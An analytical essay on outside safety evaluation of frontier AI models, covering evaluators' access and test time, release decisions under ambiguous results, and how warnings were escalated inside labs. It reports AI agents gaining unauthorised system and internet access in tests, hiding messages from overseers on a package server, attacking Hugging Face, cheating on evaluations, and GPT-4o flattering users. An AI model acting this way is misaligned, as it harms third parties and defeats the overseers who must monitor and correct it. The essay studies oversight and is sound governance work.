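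Chan gave no example of an evaluator softening a finding to please a company. METR openly criticised the o3 test and kept working with OpenAI, so dependence does not stop every evaluator from speaking out. Dependence may have more effect on what evaluators dare to ask for, which outsiders seldom see.

Developers and outside evaluators have published some details of the access evaluators had for particular tests. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes the company's work with those two government bodies. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers models that several developers were using internally, and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the newest arrangement.

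| Models tested | Outside evaluator | Time and access | Stated by |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 (2025) | METR | "Relatively short time"; early checkpoints and launch candidates | TechCrunch; Future of Life Institute |
| Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 (2025) | UK AI Security Institute and US counterpart | Tests before and after release; versions with no, some and full safeguards; internal documents; daily contact at critical stages | Anthropic |
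| GPT-5 (2025) | METR and others | Early checkpoints; for some testers, fewer safeguards or the raw chain of thought | OpenAI |
| Developers' best internal models (early 2026) | METR | Raw chains of thought; non-public information about internal use and monitoring | METR |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (June 2026) | METR | Final checkpoint, a "railfree" version and the raw chain of thought | METR |
| Selected OpenAI models (from November 2026) | Apollo Research | Six people for four months; training data, flagged behaviour and records of interventions | Apollo Research; ITPro |

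METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* also lists a September 2026 evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, carried out in partnership with Anthropic.

METR's access to the models has clearly deepened. It is much harder to judge how the time it gets has changed, because the only definite duration in the table is for a pilot unconnected to any launch. Developers could settle this by publishing, for each model, the date outside evaluators first had working access and the release date.

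### How a usage cap blurs a result

Suppose four organisations share a connection that allows 20 runs of a long cybersecurity task per day, or five each. One of them has the model for five days and spends the first on setup, which leaves time for 20 runs. The model succeeds in ten. The measured success rate is 50 per cent, but another 20 runs could easily give a different figure. The usual approximation for the 95 per cent margin of error is:

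margin = 1.96 × √[p(1 − p)/n]

p is the measured success rate and n is the number of independent runs. With 20 runs the margin is 22 percentage points, so the true rate could plausibly be from 28 to 72 per cent. The last column below concerns a different risk, that a model with a true success rate of one in 20 fails every run in the test.

| Arrangement | Runs | Margin at 50% | Chance of seeing no success if the true rate is 5% |
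|---|---|---|---|
| Shared connection, 5 days | 20 | ±22 points | 36% |
| Own connection, 5 days | 80 | ±11 points | 2% |
| Shared connection, 21 days | 100 | ±10 points | under 1% |

An attacker can keep trying, and a model that succeeds 5 per cent of the time has a 92 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 50 attempts. A test that misses such an ability a third of the time is a weak basis for ruling it out.

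In practice, evaluators are often worse off because they have to spread their runs over many tasks. METR gave GPT-5.6 Sol more than 100 coding tasks. At five runs a day, attempting each of 100 tasks once would take 20 days. Testers may also have to discard runs in which the model cheated. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* reports that leaving out such runs would have removed data from some of METR's most informative tasks. If our evaluator discarded eight of its 20 runs, the margin would widen to about 28 points.

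A higher cap solves only part of this. If the prompts are badly designed, eighty runs measure precisely how the model performs with those prompts, and people need days to notice and correct the problem.

### Anthropic's incidents in a partner's test environment

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity evaluations. The tests ran in an outside partner's environment, where someone had left internet access open by mistake. Anthropic had supplied the models without their cyber safeguards, as such tests require, and the models had been told in their instructions that they had no internet access.

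Anthropic later wrote that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. It had no process for verifying that the environment was closed off, no explicit limits in the instructions, and no monitoring that could intervene during a run. Its account does not say which organisation was supposed to check the setup. A partner might reasonably assume that a company lending out an unprotected model has approved the place where it will run, while the company might assume that security specialists have closed off their own laboratory. Anthropic sampled transcripts only after the fact, so it had little chance of catching the mistake in time.

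Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity evaluations of unreleased models and resumed them under new rules. It asked every organisation that tests such models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to them:

- run tests without internet access by default, and verify this before every evaluation;
- test the isolation of the environment beforehand, under close human supervision;
- confirm that each task has a solution, since a model facing an impossible one is more likely to go looking elsewhere;
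- tell the model which systems and actions are in and out of bounds;
- monitor every run as it happens, alert a person if the model goes out of bounds, and end the exercise.

These rules cover the gaps that Anthropic identified, and the company now follows them internally too. But they leave most of the checking to the partner, and Anthropic does not promise that its own staff will confirm the setup before handing over a model. A second check by the developer would take little effort and would help prevent the kind of mistake that caused the incidents.

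Some tests do need internet access. In a separate incident reported on 4 August, the UK institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took unauthorised actions online. For such tests, Anthropic plans to work out with the evaluator beforehand whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that exceeds its authorised limits.

The new checks take time, and partners cannot finish them in advance because they require the model under test. If the checks took two of the four test days in the earlier example, the evaluator would have ten runs left and a margin of 31 points. A developer that adds safety checks to an outside test should also lengthen the test.

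### Why developers limit access

The July incidents support the developers' main argument, that a powerful model without safeguards is dangerous to hand out. OpenAI says that deeper access requires strict security. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) adds that some information about the company's safety work could help malicious actors, and that other details, such as computing power and training methods, are commercially sensitive. Evaluators take the danger seriously too. The UK institute uses code names for the companies and tests it works on, and tells its staff only what they need to know.

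Some tests also need equipment that outsiders lack. Before releasing its open-weight gpt-oss models, OpenAI retrained them to find out how dangerous a malicious user could make them. It judged that few outsiders could repeat such large experiments, so it asked outside reviewers to assess its methods and results over several weeks. Their advice changed the final procedure. Such a review uses little of an evaluator's time and computing power, but the reviewers mostly see data from experiments the developer chose to run.

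Developers have good reason to make evaluators work on company hardware for security, and to redact descriptions of training methods to protect commercial secrets. These reasons don't explain why a test should last only five days or why four organisations should share one connection. A shortage of computing power before a launch might explain the cap on usage, but the developer could reserve capacity for outsiders when it plans the launch.

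### Minimum periods, standard terms and earlier tests

One remedy is to guarantee evaluators a minimum test period before release. The period should begin when the evaluator has a working connection to a near-final checkpoint. If it began when the contract was signed, the evaluator could lose half of it waiting for a login. Guaranteeing only a number of days would also leave the usage cap in place. In the earlier example, five days with a private connection allowed 80 runs, nearly as many as three weeks with a shared one.

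No single minimum testing period suits every model. Three weeks would be too long for a minor update and could be too short for a model close to a capability threshold, since developers might treat the minimum as the normal allowance. The UK institute's tiers suggest a better rule, in which evaluators are automatically entitled to more time if the quick tests produce a worrying result. The institute has also considered doing most of its testing on a "proxy", an earlier, similar model, but it did not know how similar the proxy would have to be.

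Standard access terms would reduce the dependence that Chan described. If every qualified evaluator got the same model versions, documents and usage limits, evaluators would have less reason to fear losing access for criticising a developer. Developers would still choose whom to invite, unless someone else decided who was qualified.

Marius Hobbhahn, Apollo Research's chief executive, wants outsiders to test models during training. He argued that release is "no longer the important barrier for harm", and developers test models before internal use for the same reason. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) uses the example of the Hugging Face attack, which arose long before there was a final checkpoint for outsiders to test. It adds that many risks depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every place where staff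 use a model, and that querying the model reveals little about those procedures.

METR's Frontier Risk Report already separates outside assessment from model launches. It examined companies instead of single models, and METR designed the exercise to be repeated periodically, so delays in training a model don't reduce the time for assessment. Such an exercise needs tests of individual models between rounds, as do Anthropic's Risk Reports.

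### Embedded evaluators

Outsiders who work inside a company for months could avoid many of these waits. In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to embedding outside evaluators, and Altman promised to give OpenAI's embedded evaluators "employee-like access". Both companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that includes a pledge to work with outside auditors or evaluators.

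Anthropic first named Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for the work and already runs a joint business group with Accenture. In an open letter, a group of evaluators objected to embedded evaluators having other significant business with the labs they assess.

Anthropic's agreement with METR, announced on 15 October, is much stronger. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture remain off limits. Anthropic cannot veto findings about risks, incidents or practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, but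 METR may challenge them in public. Days earlier, Reuters had reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking significant control over what evaluators published. Anthropic's concession suggests a company can protect its secrets without approving every report.

Anthropic is developing three tiers of access for outside evaluators. METR is in the highest, and SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in the lowest, where evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish. SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August Risk Report, and Anthropic says it will consider widening SecureBio's access afterwards.

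OpenAI announced its arrangements with outside evaluators in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* on 16 November. Apollo will study whether models try to subvert their developers' control and whether anyone would notice. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests. METR will examine OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning and can set its own priorities within that run, though OpenAI acknowledged that the scope is narrower than METR had proposed. Goodfire will analyse the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, which Zvi thought looked much like contract work. Under the terms Zvi quotes, OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence but cannot demand a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable.

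Boise State Public Radio reported that Tomek Korbak, whom OpenAI had recently fired, accused the company of quietly retreating from Altman's promise. Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for the outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face attack, so he knows the subject well, though he also has an obvious grievance. The published terms support his main point, since they give each evaluator a selected part of what an employee could see. Zvi agreed that the pilot falls short of the promise but welcomed it as a useful voluntary step.

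Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings carry little weight in decisions. Even evaluators working inside a lab can quickly run short of time, as the Hugging Face investigation shows. Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, reports in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that the three investigators had two days on site at first and six in all. They had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than that of human researchers. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, said the agents' results were often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. The three investigators had at most 18 working days on site between them, whereas Apollo's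 team of six will have about 500 over its four months.

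## Inconclusive results and the release decision

More time and better access help only if testing can settle the question. For some dangerous abilities, testers can finish every planned test and still not know whether the model would help a real attacker. Someone still has to decide whether to release the model, and that decision depends largely on what the company does by default when evidence is unclear.

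### Why passing a test settles so little

Quick tests of biological knowledge can rule out a danger more easily than confirm one. A model that answers every question may still be of little use to a novice who has never handled laboratory equipment and cannot tell a good answer from a bad one.

In February 2026 Anthropic wrote that its models passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly and easily. It could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not support a strong argument that it was high either. The company called this a "zone of ambiguity" and admitted that its capability thresholds were far more ambiguous than it had expected. It had hoped that a model crossing a threshold would help persuade other developers and governments to act, but its own uncertainty left it with a weak case.

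According to the Frontier Model Forum, one of the hardest parts of an assessment is deciding what level of performance matters. One method is to compare experts with novices who use the model. If the novices do much worse on key tasks, the developer can conclude that lack of expertise is still a barrier to an attack.

The answer depends heavily on the kind of task. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices difficult biology problems to solve on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices who could use AI models were about four times as accurate as those who had only the internet. They also beat experts on three of the four problem sets with expert scores. The study had only 57 participants, none of whom did laboratory work.

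### A laboratory trial without a clear answer

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether this help carries over to a real laboratory. Anthropic supported the trial, and the Frontier Model Forum was one of its funders. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to two groups. In one group, 77 people could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. The other 76 had only the internet.

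Between 26 June and 22 August 2025, the participants had 39 four-hour sessions. They worked alone, without instructions, on tasks that resemble the steps for making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The main measure was how many participants completed all three core tasks, which were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus.

Four people with access to models completed all three (5.2 per cent), compared with five people without (6.6 per cent). The group with models did better on four of the five tasks and got further through nearly every procedure, but none of the differences in task success was statistically significant across all participants. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

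These results are less reassuring than they look, because so few people finished. The researchers planned the trial assuming that about 19 per cent of the internet group and 40 per cent of the model group would succeed. At the internet group's actual success rate, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. By the usual approximation, a trial with an 80 per cent chance of detecting it would need roughly 600 people, four times as many as this one had.

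Hong and colleagues therefore combined the data from all five tasks in an analysis they had not planned in advance. They estimated that access to models multiplied novices' success rate on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. This means that access could have lowered the success rate somewhat or more than doubled it.

The trial also fell behind the technology while it was running. Participants got access to GPT-5 only on 7 August and to Claude Opus 4.1 on 18 August, four days before the last session. Hong and colleagues published their results on 18 February 2026, almost eight months after the first session. By then, Anthropic was already assessing Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers caution against using the results as an estimate of the worst that frontier models could do.

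A trial like this is more useful as a reference point than as a test of one release. The Frontier Model Forum suggests running such studies periodically and using them to calibrate quicker tests. If a new model scores about the same on quick tests as the models in the trial, the trial's upper estimate of 2.62 probably still applies, but the trial is weak evidence about a model that scores much higher.

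### How the default decides

Suppose a company considers a model too dangerous to release without stronger safeguards if the model doubles a novice's success on a typical laboratory task. Suppose also that the trial had tested the model the company now wants to release. Under a "release default", the company releases the model unless its tests show that it is dangerous, whereas under a "hold default" the company waits until its tests show that the model is safe.

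The trial's interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62. Because it includes the threshold of 2, testers have shown neither that the model is dangerous nor that it is safe. A company that releases by default launches the model, while one that holds by default waits. The other two results in this table are invented for comparison.

| Estimated effect on success | Release default | Hold default |
|---|---|---|
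| 1.1 to 1.8 times | Release | Release |
| 0.74 to 2.62 times (Hong and colleagues) | Release | Hold |
| 2.3 to 3.4 times | Hold | Hold |

The default matters only when the evidence is unclear. If the default is to release, a company that cuts its tests short to meet a launch date also makes them less likely to stop the launch, because a smaller trial produces a wider confidence interval, which is less likely to lie entirely above the danger level.

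If the default is to hold a release when results are inconclusive, poor testing delays the company's product, which gives managers a reason to fund good tests. This default also pressures evaluators to reach a convenient finding, and the wait may never end. If a conclusive study takes eight months and the company trains a better model every four, each model will be out of date before anyone clears it. Meanwhile, people who would have used the models for harmless work lose the benefit.

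### Anthropic's safeguards for Claude Opus 4

A company can avoid both outcomes by releasing the model with safeguards strong enough for the more dangerous possibility. Anthropic did this with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Its policy at the time required stronger protections unless it had determined that a model was sufficiently far below a capability threshold. Anthropic had not determined whether Opus 4 needed the protections of its "ASL-3" standard, so it applied them as a precaution.

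The company could do this without a long delay because it had started preparing early. It had concluded that its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not need ASL-3 protections, but expected that a model might soon need them. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the preparations that followed. Without them, the same policy would have held back the release by default. Anthropic did not apply the precaution to every new model, and released Claude Sonnet 4 under the lower standard.

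The protections included classifiers that block requests for help with weapons and more than 100 security controls against theft of the model. The classifiers needed extra computing power and sometimes blocked legitimate requests. Anthropic limited these drawbacks by aiming the classifiers at extended help with a weapon, and did not try to block every commonly available fact about dangerous chemicals.

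Anthropic said that it might remove or adjust the protections if further tests showed that Opus 4 was below the threshold. Nine months later the company was still improving them, and the evidence on biological risk was still ambiguous. A temporary precaution can easily become permanent in this way, partly because a company with safeguards in place has less reason to find out whether it needs them. But Anthropic did look for more evidence, and the safeguards were affordable, so the decision still seems right.

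This precautionary approach is much harder to apply to more dangerous models. Anthropic wrote in 2026 that the safeguards its earlier policy required at higher levels might be impossible for one company to achieve alone. In that case, an ambiguous result would have meant an indefinite halt. This risk was one reason for the February rewrite, which separated what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. The company no longer makes a promise it might not be able to keep, but the change weakens the automatic precaution for the models that could do the most harm.

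### OpenAI's classification of Astra

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that its model Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI based this on a few days of internal evaluations and on expert assessments, and did not yet claim that Astra had crossed the threshold. As a precaution, it paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent, including in training and evaluation. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) still called the evidence preliminary.

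OpenAI settled the question in less than four weeks. Astra had scored 100 per cent on a benchmark in which models write attacks for known software flaws, but the company was concerned that it might have seen the answers in training. OpenAI therefore built a new version of the benchmark from 20 flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did well on these too, and during this test it also found and used two previously unknown flaws. In further expert-led tests, it built working attacks on a well-protected browser and operating system. On 1 September OpenAI classified the model as Critical.

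Cybersecurity testers can resolve an ambiguous result quickly because an attack on software either works or fails, and they can safely try it on an isolated computer. Testers of biological risk cannot build a weapon to find out whether a model's advice was good. They have to use substitute tasks and human volunteers, and estimate what the results mean for a real attack. A policy that allows four weeks to resolve an ambiguous result might therefore work well for cybersecurity but badly for biology.

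The classification did not rule out a release. Khaleej Times' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model* (2026) reported that Altman had written in August that OpenAI was working to make Astra generally available. Under the company's policy, the decision then depended mainly on whether the safeguards were good enough, and in September OpenAI concluded that they were. Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in a set of tests that tried to get round its cybersecurity protections, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Other safeguards had to stop the rest, so someone still had to judge how much protection was enough. That judgement is easier than estimating the harm a model could do, because red-teamers can attack the safeguards repeatedly and measure how often they fail.

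Much of the disruption from safeguards falls on legitimate users. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that Astra's safeguards might mistake ordinary activity for misuse and slow, pause or stop it, even when it was unrelated to cybersecurity. ChatGPT users may be able to review the action and continue, but a task that runs through OpenAI's API stops. OpenAI expected more of this disruption at launch than it ultimately wanted, including for people who defend computer systems.

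False alarms disrupt long tasks the most. Suppose a monitor wrongly flags one harmless action in 1,000, independently of the others. It interrupts about 1 per cent of tasks that take ten actions, but 39 per cent of tasks that take 500. A false alarm rate that hardly matters in a short conversation can make a model unreliable for the long tasks that companies most want to give it.

### The GPT-4o update

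Results can also be ambiguous when favourable measurements conflict with people's impressions. On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on 27 April to reduce the problem and began restoring the previous version the next day.

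*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, OpenAI's post-mortem of 2 May 2025, reports that the update's automated evaluations had generally looked good and that the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers, whose job was to talk to the model and judge its behaviour, had said that it "felt" slightly off. Their main worry was its tone and style, and none of them explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI had to weigh these vague doubts against the positive measurements, and it decided to launch, which it later called "the wrong call".

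The positive measurements were weaker evidence than they appeared. The update had added a training reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. The company believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward that had limited sycophancy. Its trial with users also relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People often like flattery, so a trial that measured approval was badly suited to detecting excessive flattery.

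OpenAI had no evaluation for sycophancy in its release process, although its researchers were working on related problems such as emotional reliance. It used its evaluations of deception and hallucination mostly to track progress, so poor results did not directly block a launch. The testers' doubts were therefore the only warning, and OpenAI had no clear rule for acting on them.

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to:

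- treat problems such as deception, unreliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch;
- block launches on the basis of indirect measurements or testers' impressions, even when trials with users look good;
- explicitly approve a model's behaviour before each launch;
- add evaluations for sycophancy;
- in some cases, let volunteers try a model before its general release.

These promises directly address the failure OpenAI described, but the company made them within days of the rollback, before it could test them on a difficult launch. In its later account of Astra, expert judgement contributed to a major safety decision, but the benchmark results supported the same decision. Better evidence that the new rule works would be a launch that OpenAI delayed because its testers were worried about a model despite its excellent scores.

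### Deciding in advance what an unclear result means

A company can reduce arguments about ambiguous results by writing its decision rule before testing starts. The rule should give an action for results that show danger, results that show safety and results that show neither. If the action for an unclear result is to add safeguards, the rule should state what evidence would justify removing them and when the company will revisit that evidence.

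Hong and colleagues' trial shows why it helps to commit to a main measure early. Among the 128 participants who attended nearly all the sessions, 80 per cent of those with models succeeded at growing cells, compared with 63 per cent of those without, a statistically significant difference. Researchers who wanted an alarming headline could have presented that as the main result after seeing the data. Because the team had registered its main measure in advance, readers can see that it found no significant difference on that measure.

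The same trial shows the drawback of fixing a plan too early. The researchers badly misjudged the success rates, and they later decided that the amount of virus participants had to produce was unrealistic for the experiment. They lowered the requirement after the study had ended but before they knew who had used models, so they could not have chosen a level that favoured either group. A developer could allow similar changes to a test until its staff have seen the results.

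Rules tied to a particular score also become outdated quickly. A rule based on the benchmark on which Astra scored 100 per cent would have relied on a test that OpenAI no longer fully trusted. Anthropic wrote its thresholds in advance, and the results were still ambiguous. Written rules are most useful for deciding what happens when results are ambiguous, because the company can agree on a precaution before anyone knows which launch it will delay.

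### Letting testers' doubts block a launch

A company that allows vague concerns to block a launch will sometimes delay a good model. Suppose it prepares 20 model updates, two of which have a serious fault. Its testers have vague concerns about both faulty updates and four of the 18 good ones. If every concern blocks a launch, the company stops both faulty updates but also delays four good ones, so two in three concerns are false alarms. If it ignores them all, it releases both faulty updates.

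OpenAI has not published how often its testers raised similar doubts about earlier updates that turned out well. If they often did, the decision to launch was more understandable than it looks in hindsight. Managers also learn to ignore warnings when false alarms are frequent, which is one way organisations come to treat signs of danger as normal.

When a tester senses a problem, the company can limit the delay by pausing the launch for only a few days while the tester and an evaluator work out what is wrong and design a small test for it. With GPT-4o, they might have asked the model to assess a series of bad plans and counted how often it praised them. In the example of 20 updates, a three-day hold for each objection would delay the four good updates by 12 days in total. That is a small delay for an update the company can withdraw within a day or so, and it is smaller still compared with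 the harm from a model whose weights the company publishes and cannot take back.

The hold also needs a default outcome, since the small test may be inconclusive too. The company could release a minor update to a few volunteers and watch for the suspected fault. For a model that might help someone build a weapon, it would be safer to keep the previous version in use until the testers have an answer.

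## Unclear ownership and escalation

A tester's doubts can pause a launch only if they reach someone with the authority to pause it. In a large company, it is often unclear who has that authority. Naming an "owner" for a test or safeguard may not resolve this, because people use the word for four different roles.

### Four meanings of ownership

The "owner" of the monitoring for a test may be the person who does it, the person who is accountable if the monitoring fails, the person who has authority to stop the test, or the person who must be told about problems. One person can fill all four roles in a small company, but a frontier lab usually divides them among several people and can easily leave one unassigned.

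| Role | What happens if nobody has it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Doing the work | The task stays undone | Two teams each expect the other to read the overnight logs |
| Being answerable | People do their own parts, but nobody checks the whole | Engineers patch each hole, and the same problem returns every month |
| Authority to stop | People see the danger and watch it continue | An analyst spends a weekend looking for a manager who can end the run |
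| Having to be told | People who could act do not know | The analyst ends the run, but the team training the next model never hears why |

A company that misidentifies the gap will choose the wrong remedy. Hiring another analyst helps if nobody is reading the logs, but not if the analysts already know about the problem and lack permission to end the run.

Many companies record roles in a RACI chart, which lists who is responsible, accountable, consulted and informed. It has no separate column for who can stop the work, because the accountable person normally has that power. This is fine when a project's manager is in the office every day, but riskier for a test that can go wrong overnight, when the person on duty needs to know whether they may stop it alone.

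### Many hands and bystanders

The political theorist Dennis Thompson described a related difficulty, which he called the problem of many hands, in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). So many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard, even in principle, to say who is morally responsible for the result.

Thompson argued that people are responsible for an outcome if their acts or omissions helped to cause it and they did not act in ignorance or under compulsion. He rejected blaming whoever is at the top, because that person may have known little, and blaming the whole organisation, because that excuses every individual in it. By his standard, a company can unintentionally leave everyone with an excuse when the staff who know about a danger lack the power to stop it and the managers who have that power do not know about the danger.

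Thompson was concerned with blame after the event. In 1968 the psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané studied what people do during an emergency. They put university students in separate rooms to talk over an intercom, and one speaker soon seemed to be having a seizure. The other voices each student heard were recordings. The researchers varied how many other people each student believed were listening.

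| Other listeners, as the student believed | Sought help before the victim's voice cut off | Sought help within six minutes | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 100% | 52 seconds |
| One | 62% | 85% | 93 seconds |
| Four | 31% | 62% | 166 seconds |

Many of the students who did nothing were visibly upset and asked the experimenter whether the victim was all right. Darley and Latané concluded that the presence of others had diffused responsibility for acting, and the students could not find out whether somebody else had already gone for help.

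The groups were small, with 13 students in the first and last rows and 26 in the middle one. The figures also describe one student's chance of helping, not the victim's chance of getting help. If five real listeners had each acted independently with a probability of 31 per cent, the chance of at least one acting in time would have been 1 − 0.69⁵, or 84 per cent, almost the same as with a single listener.

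In *Would I Be Helped?* (2020), Richard Philpot and colleagues examined security-camera footage of 219 public conflicts in Britain, the Netherlands and South Africa. At least one bystander intervened in about nine out of ten conflicts, and someone was more likely to intervene when more people were present.

Someone is probably more likely to step in during a street fight than during a lab incident, because everyone on the street can see the fight and whether anyone has intervened. At a lab, one engineer sees a strange file and another sees odd network traffic, and each may assume that the security team is handling it. These studies therefore give little reason to think that adding people makes a company less safe. They do suggest that an alert to a channel with 50 members should show who has accepted it, and should go to a named person if nobody does.

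### The warnings before the Hugging Face attack

OpenAI's August 2026 technical report on the Hugging Face attack gives an unusually detailed account of warnings inside a frontier lab. Staff are first known to have noticed the agents' behaviour about 55 days before the company connected its agents with the attack.

In May, agents in training runs began leaving messages for each other in an internal system meant only to supply software packages. Some also reached the internet when they were not supposed to. An internal team noticed both around 26 May. OpenAI does not say which team this was, whom the team told, or whether the team could have stopped the runs. *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*, by Metz and Stone, says that OpenAI knew in late May that its models were getting online, but the company's account shows only that one team knew.

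On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert about unusual activity in the research network. On-call staff promptly investigated, traced the activity to a cybersecurity evaluation and found that the agents were using the package system as a message board. They advised that the evaluation did not need to stop. This may have seemed reasonable at the time, because a cybersecurity evaluation is supposed to produce activity that looks like an attack. However, the word "advised" leaves it unclear who had the final say. OpenAI cites no rule for when such behaviour should end a test, and it began to draw up severity levels for that behaviour only after the attack.

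Late on 4 July, heavy use by the agents made the package system unavailable. The next day, responders discovered that agents had gained administrator-level control of it. They took the system offline and revoked the agents' credentials. By the end of 6 July, OpenAI had closed the known weaknesses and told the software's developer about the flaw. This was a competent response to a security problem. But OpenAI reports that the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents were not aware of the message board or of the significance of agents communicating with each other. Its on-call staff had found the board eight days earlier. The leaders had the authority to act but lacked information that their own staff had, so the missing role was the last one in the table.

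Cybersecurity evaluations resumed on 7 July. OpenAI does not say who approved the restart or what that person had to check. By the next day, agents had reached the internet again and started a new message board. The repairs addressed how the agents got in, but apparently nobody was responsible for finding out why they kept trying. Someone answerable for the agents' behaviour since May would have had reason to ask why before letting the tests continue.

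The attack on Hugging Face took place from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed a breach on 16 July, and OpenAI contacted it the next day as a customer worried about its own data. Another alert followed on 19 July. On 20 July OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and the two companies made the connection after comparing evidence.

OpenAI then stopped the evaluation, removed accounts the agents had created and shut down the message board, all on the first day. It evidently could stop a test quickly once people recognised an emergency, but finding everything that needed stopping took longer. Staff reported by 23 July that they had shut down all work involving that family of models. They later found one more version in use and shut it down on 29 July.

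All three dates fell on weekends, which OpenAI does not mention: 27 June was a Saturday, the outage came on the Independence Day weekend, and the alert of 19 July came on a Sunday. This may be coincidence, but weekend staff usually have fewer colleagues to consult, so they need a written rule more.

### Other explanations for the missed warnings

Unclear roles may be only part of the explanation. The Decoder's *New reports reveal the extent of OpenAI's loss of control* relays a Reuters account in which four people familiar with OpenAI's training procedures described many evaluations running at once and producing so much data that staff sometimes struggled to keep up. The system these models ran on was not monitored by default. Overload could explain why nobody followed up the observation in late May, but it is a poorer explanation for 27 June, when staff did investigate.

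An anonymous employee told Time, as The Decoder also reported, that models had broken out of test environments before and that staff always tried to patch the holes. If that was the normal response, each escape would have looked like a technical fault for one team to fix, and staff would have had little reason to report a pattern to anyone else.

DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, which carries a New York Times investigation, reports that two employees emailed senior executives months before the attack, saying that OpenAI was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible so that the models could launch on time. OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the company took such concerns seriously and had internal channels for them.

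The employees are anonymous, and the New York Times is suing OpenAI over copyright, but Times reporters saw the messages. If the account is right, executives had been warned and had the authority to act, and clearer roles would not have changed their answer. But the emails concerned weak monitoring in general, so they do not show that executives knew about the message board.

Outsiders have little independent evidence about May and June. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complained that the company's report includes essentially none of its employees' reasoning. Without that reasoning, it is hard to tell whether the decision on 27 June came from a lack of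 authority, a lack of information or misjudgement.

Official investigators may learn more. Axios reported in August, in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, that Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed OpenAI. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, list further inquiries by a Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several states. They warn that investigators who focus on "rogue" agents could overlook managers' decisions. The warning is fair, although the agents' behaviour also needs explaining. Records of who approved the 7 July restart and what they had been told would be more useful here than another analysis of the agents' messages.

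### OpenAI's new response rules

OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have led to an earlier response. In its August report it announced a protocol for misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour that departs from what the developer intended, as an addition to its existing incident plan. The protocol will:

- define which behaviours staff must escalate, or pass to someone with more authority, and the response for each level of severity;
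- name the teams that must take part in a response;
- clarify who may pause an activity, isolate a system, contact affected outsiders and approve a restart.

The report also sets out who at OpenAI responds to alerts from software that monitors models' chains of thought. The most serious alerts page someone at any hour, and that person may end the experiment. If the safety, security and research teams cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

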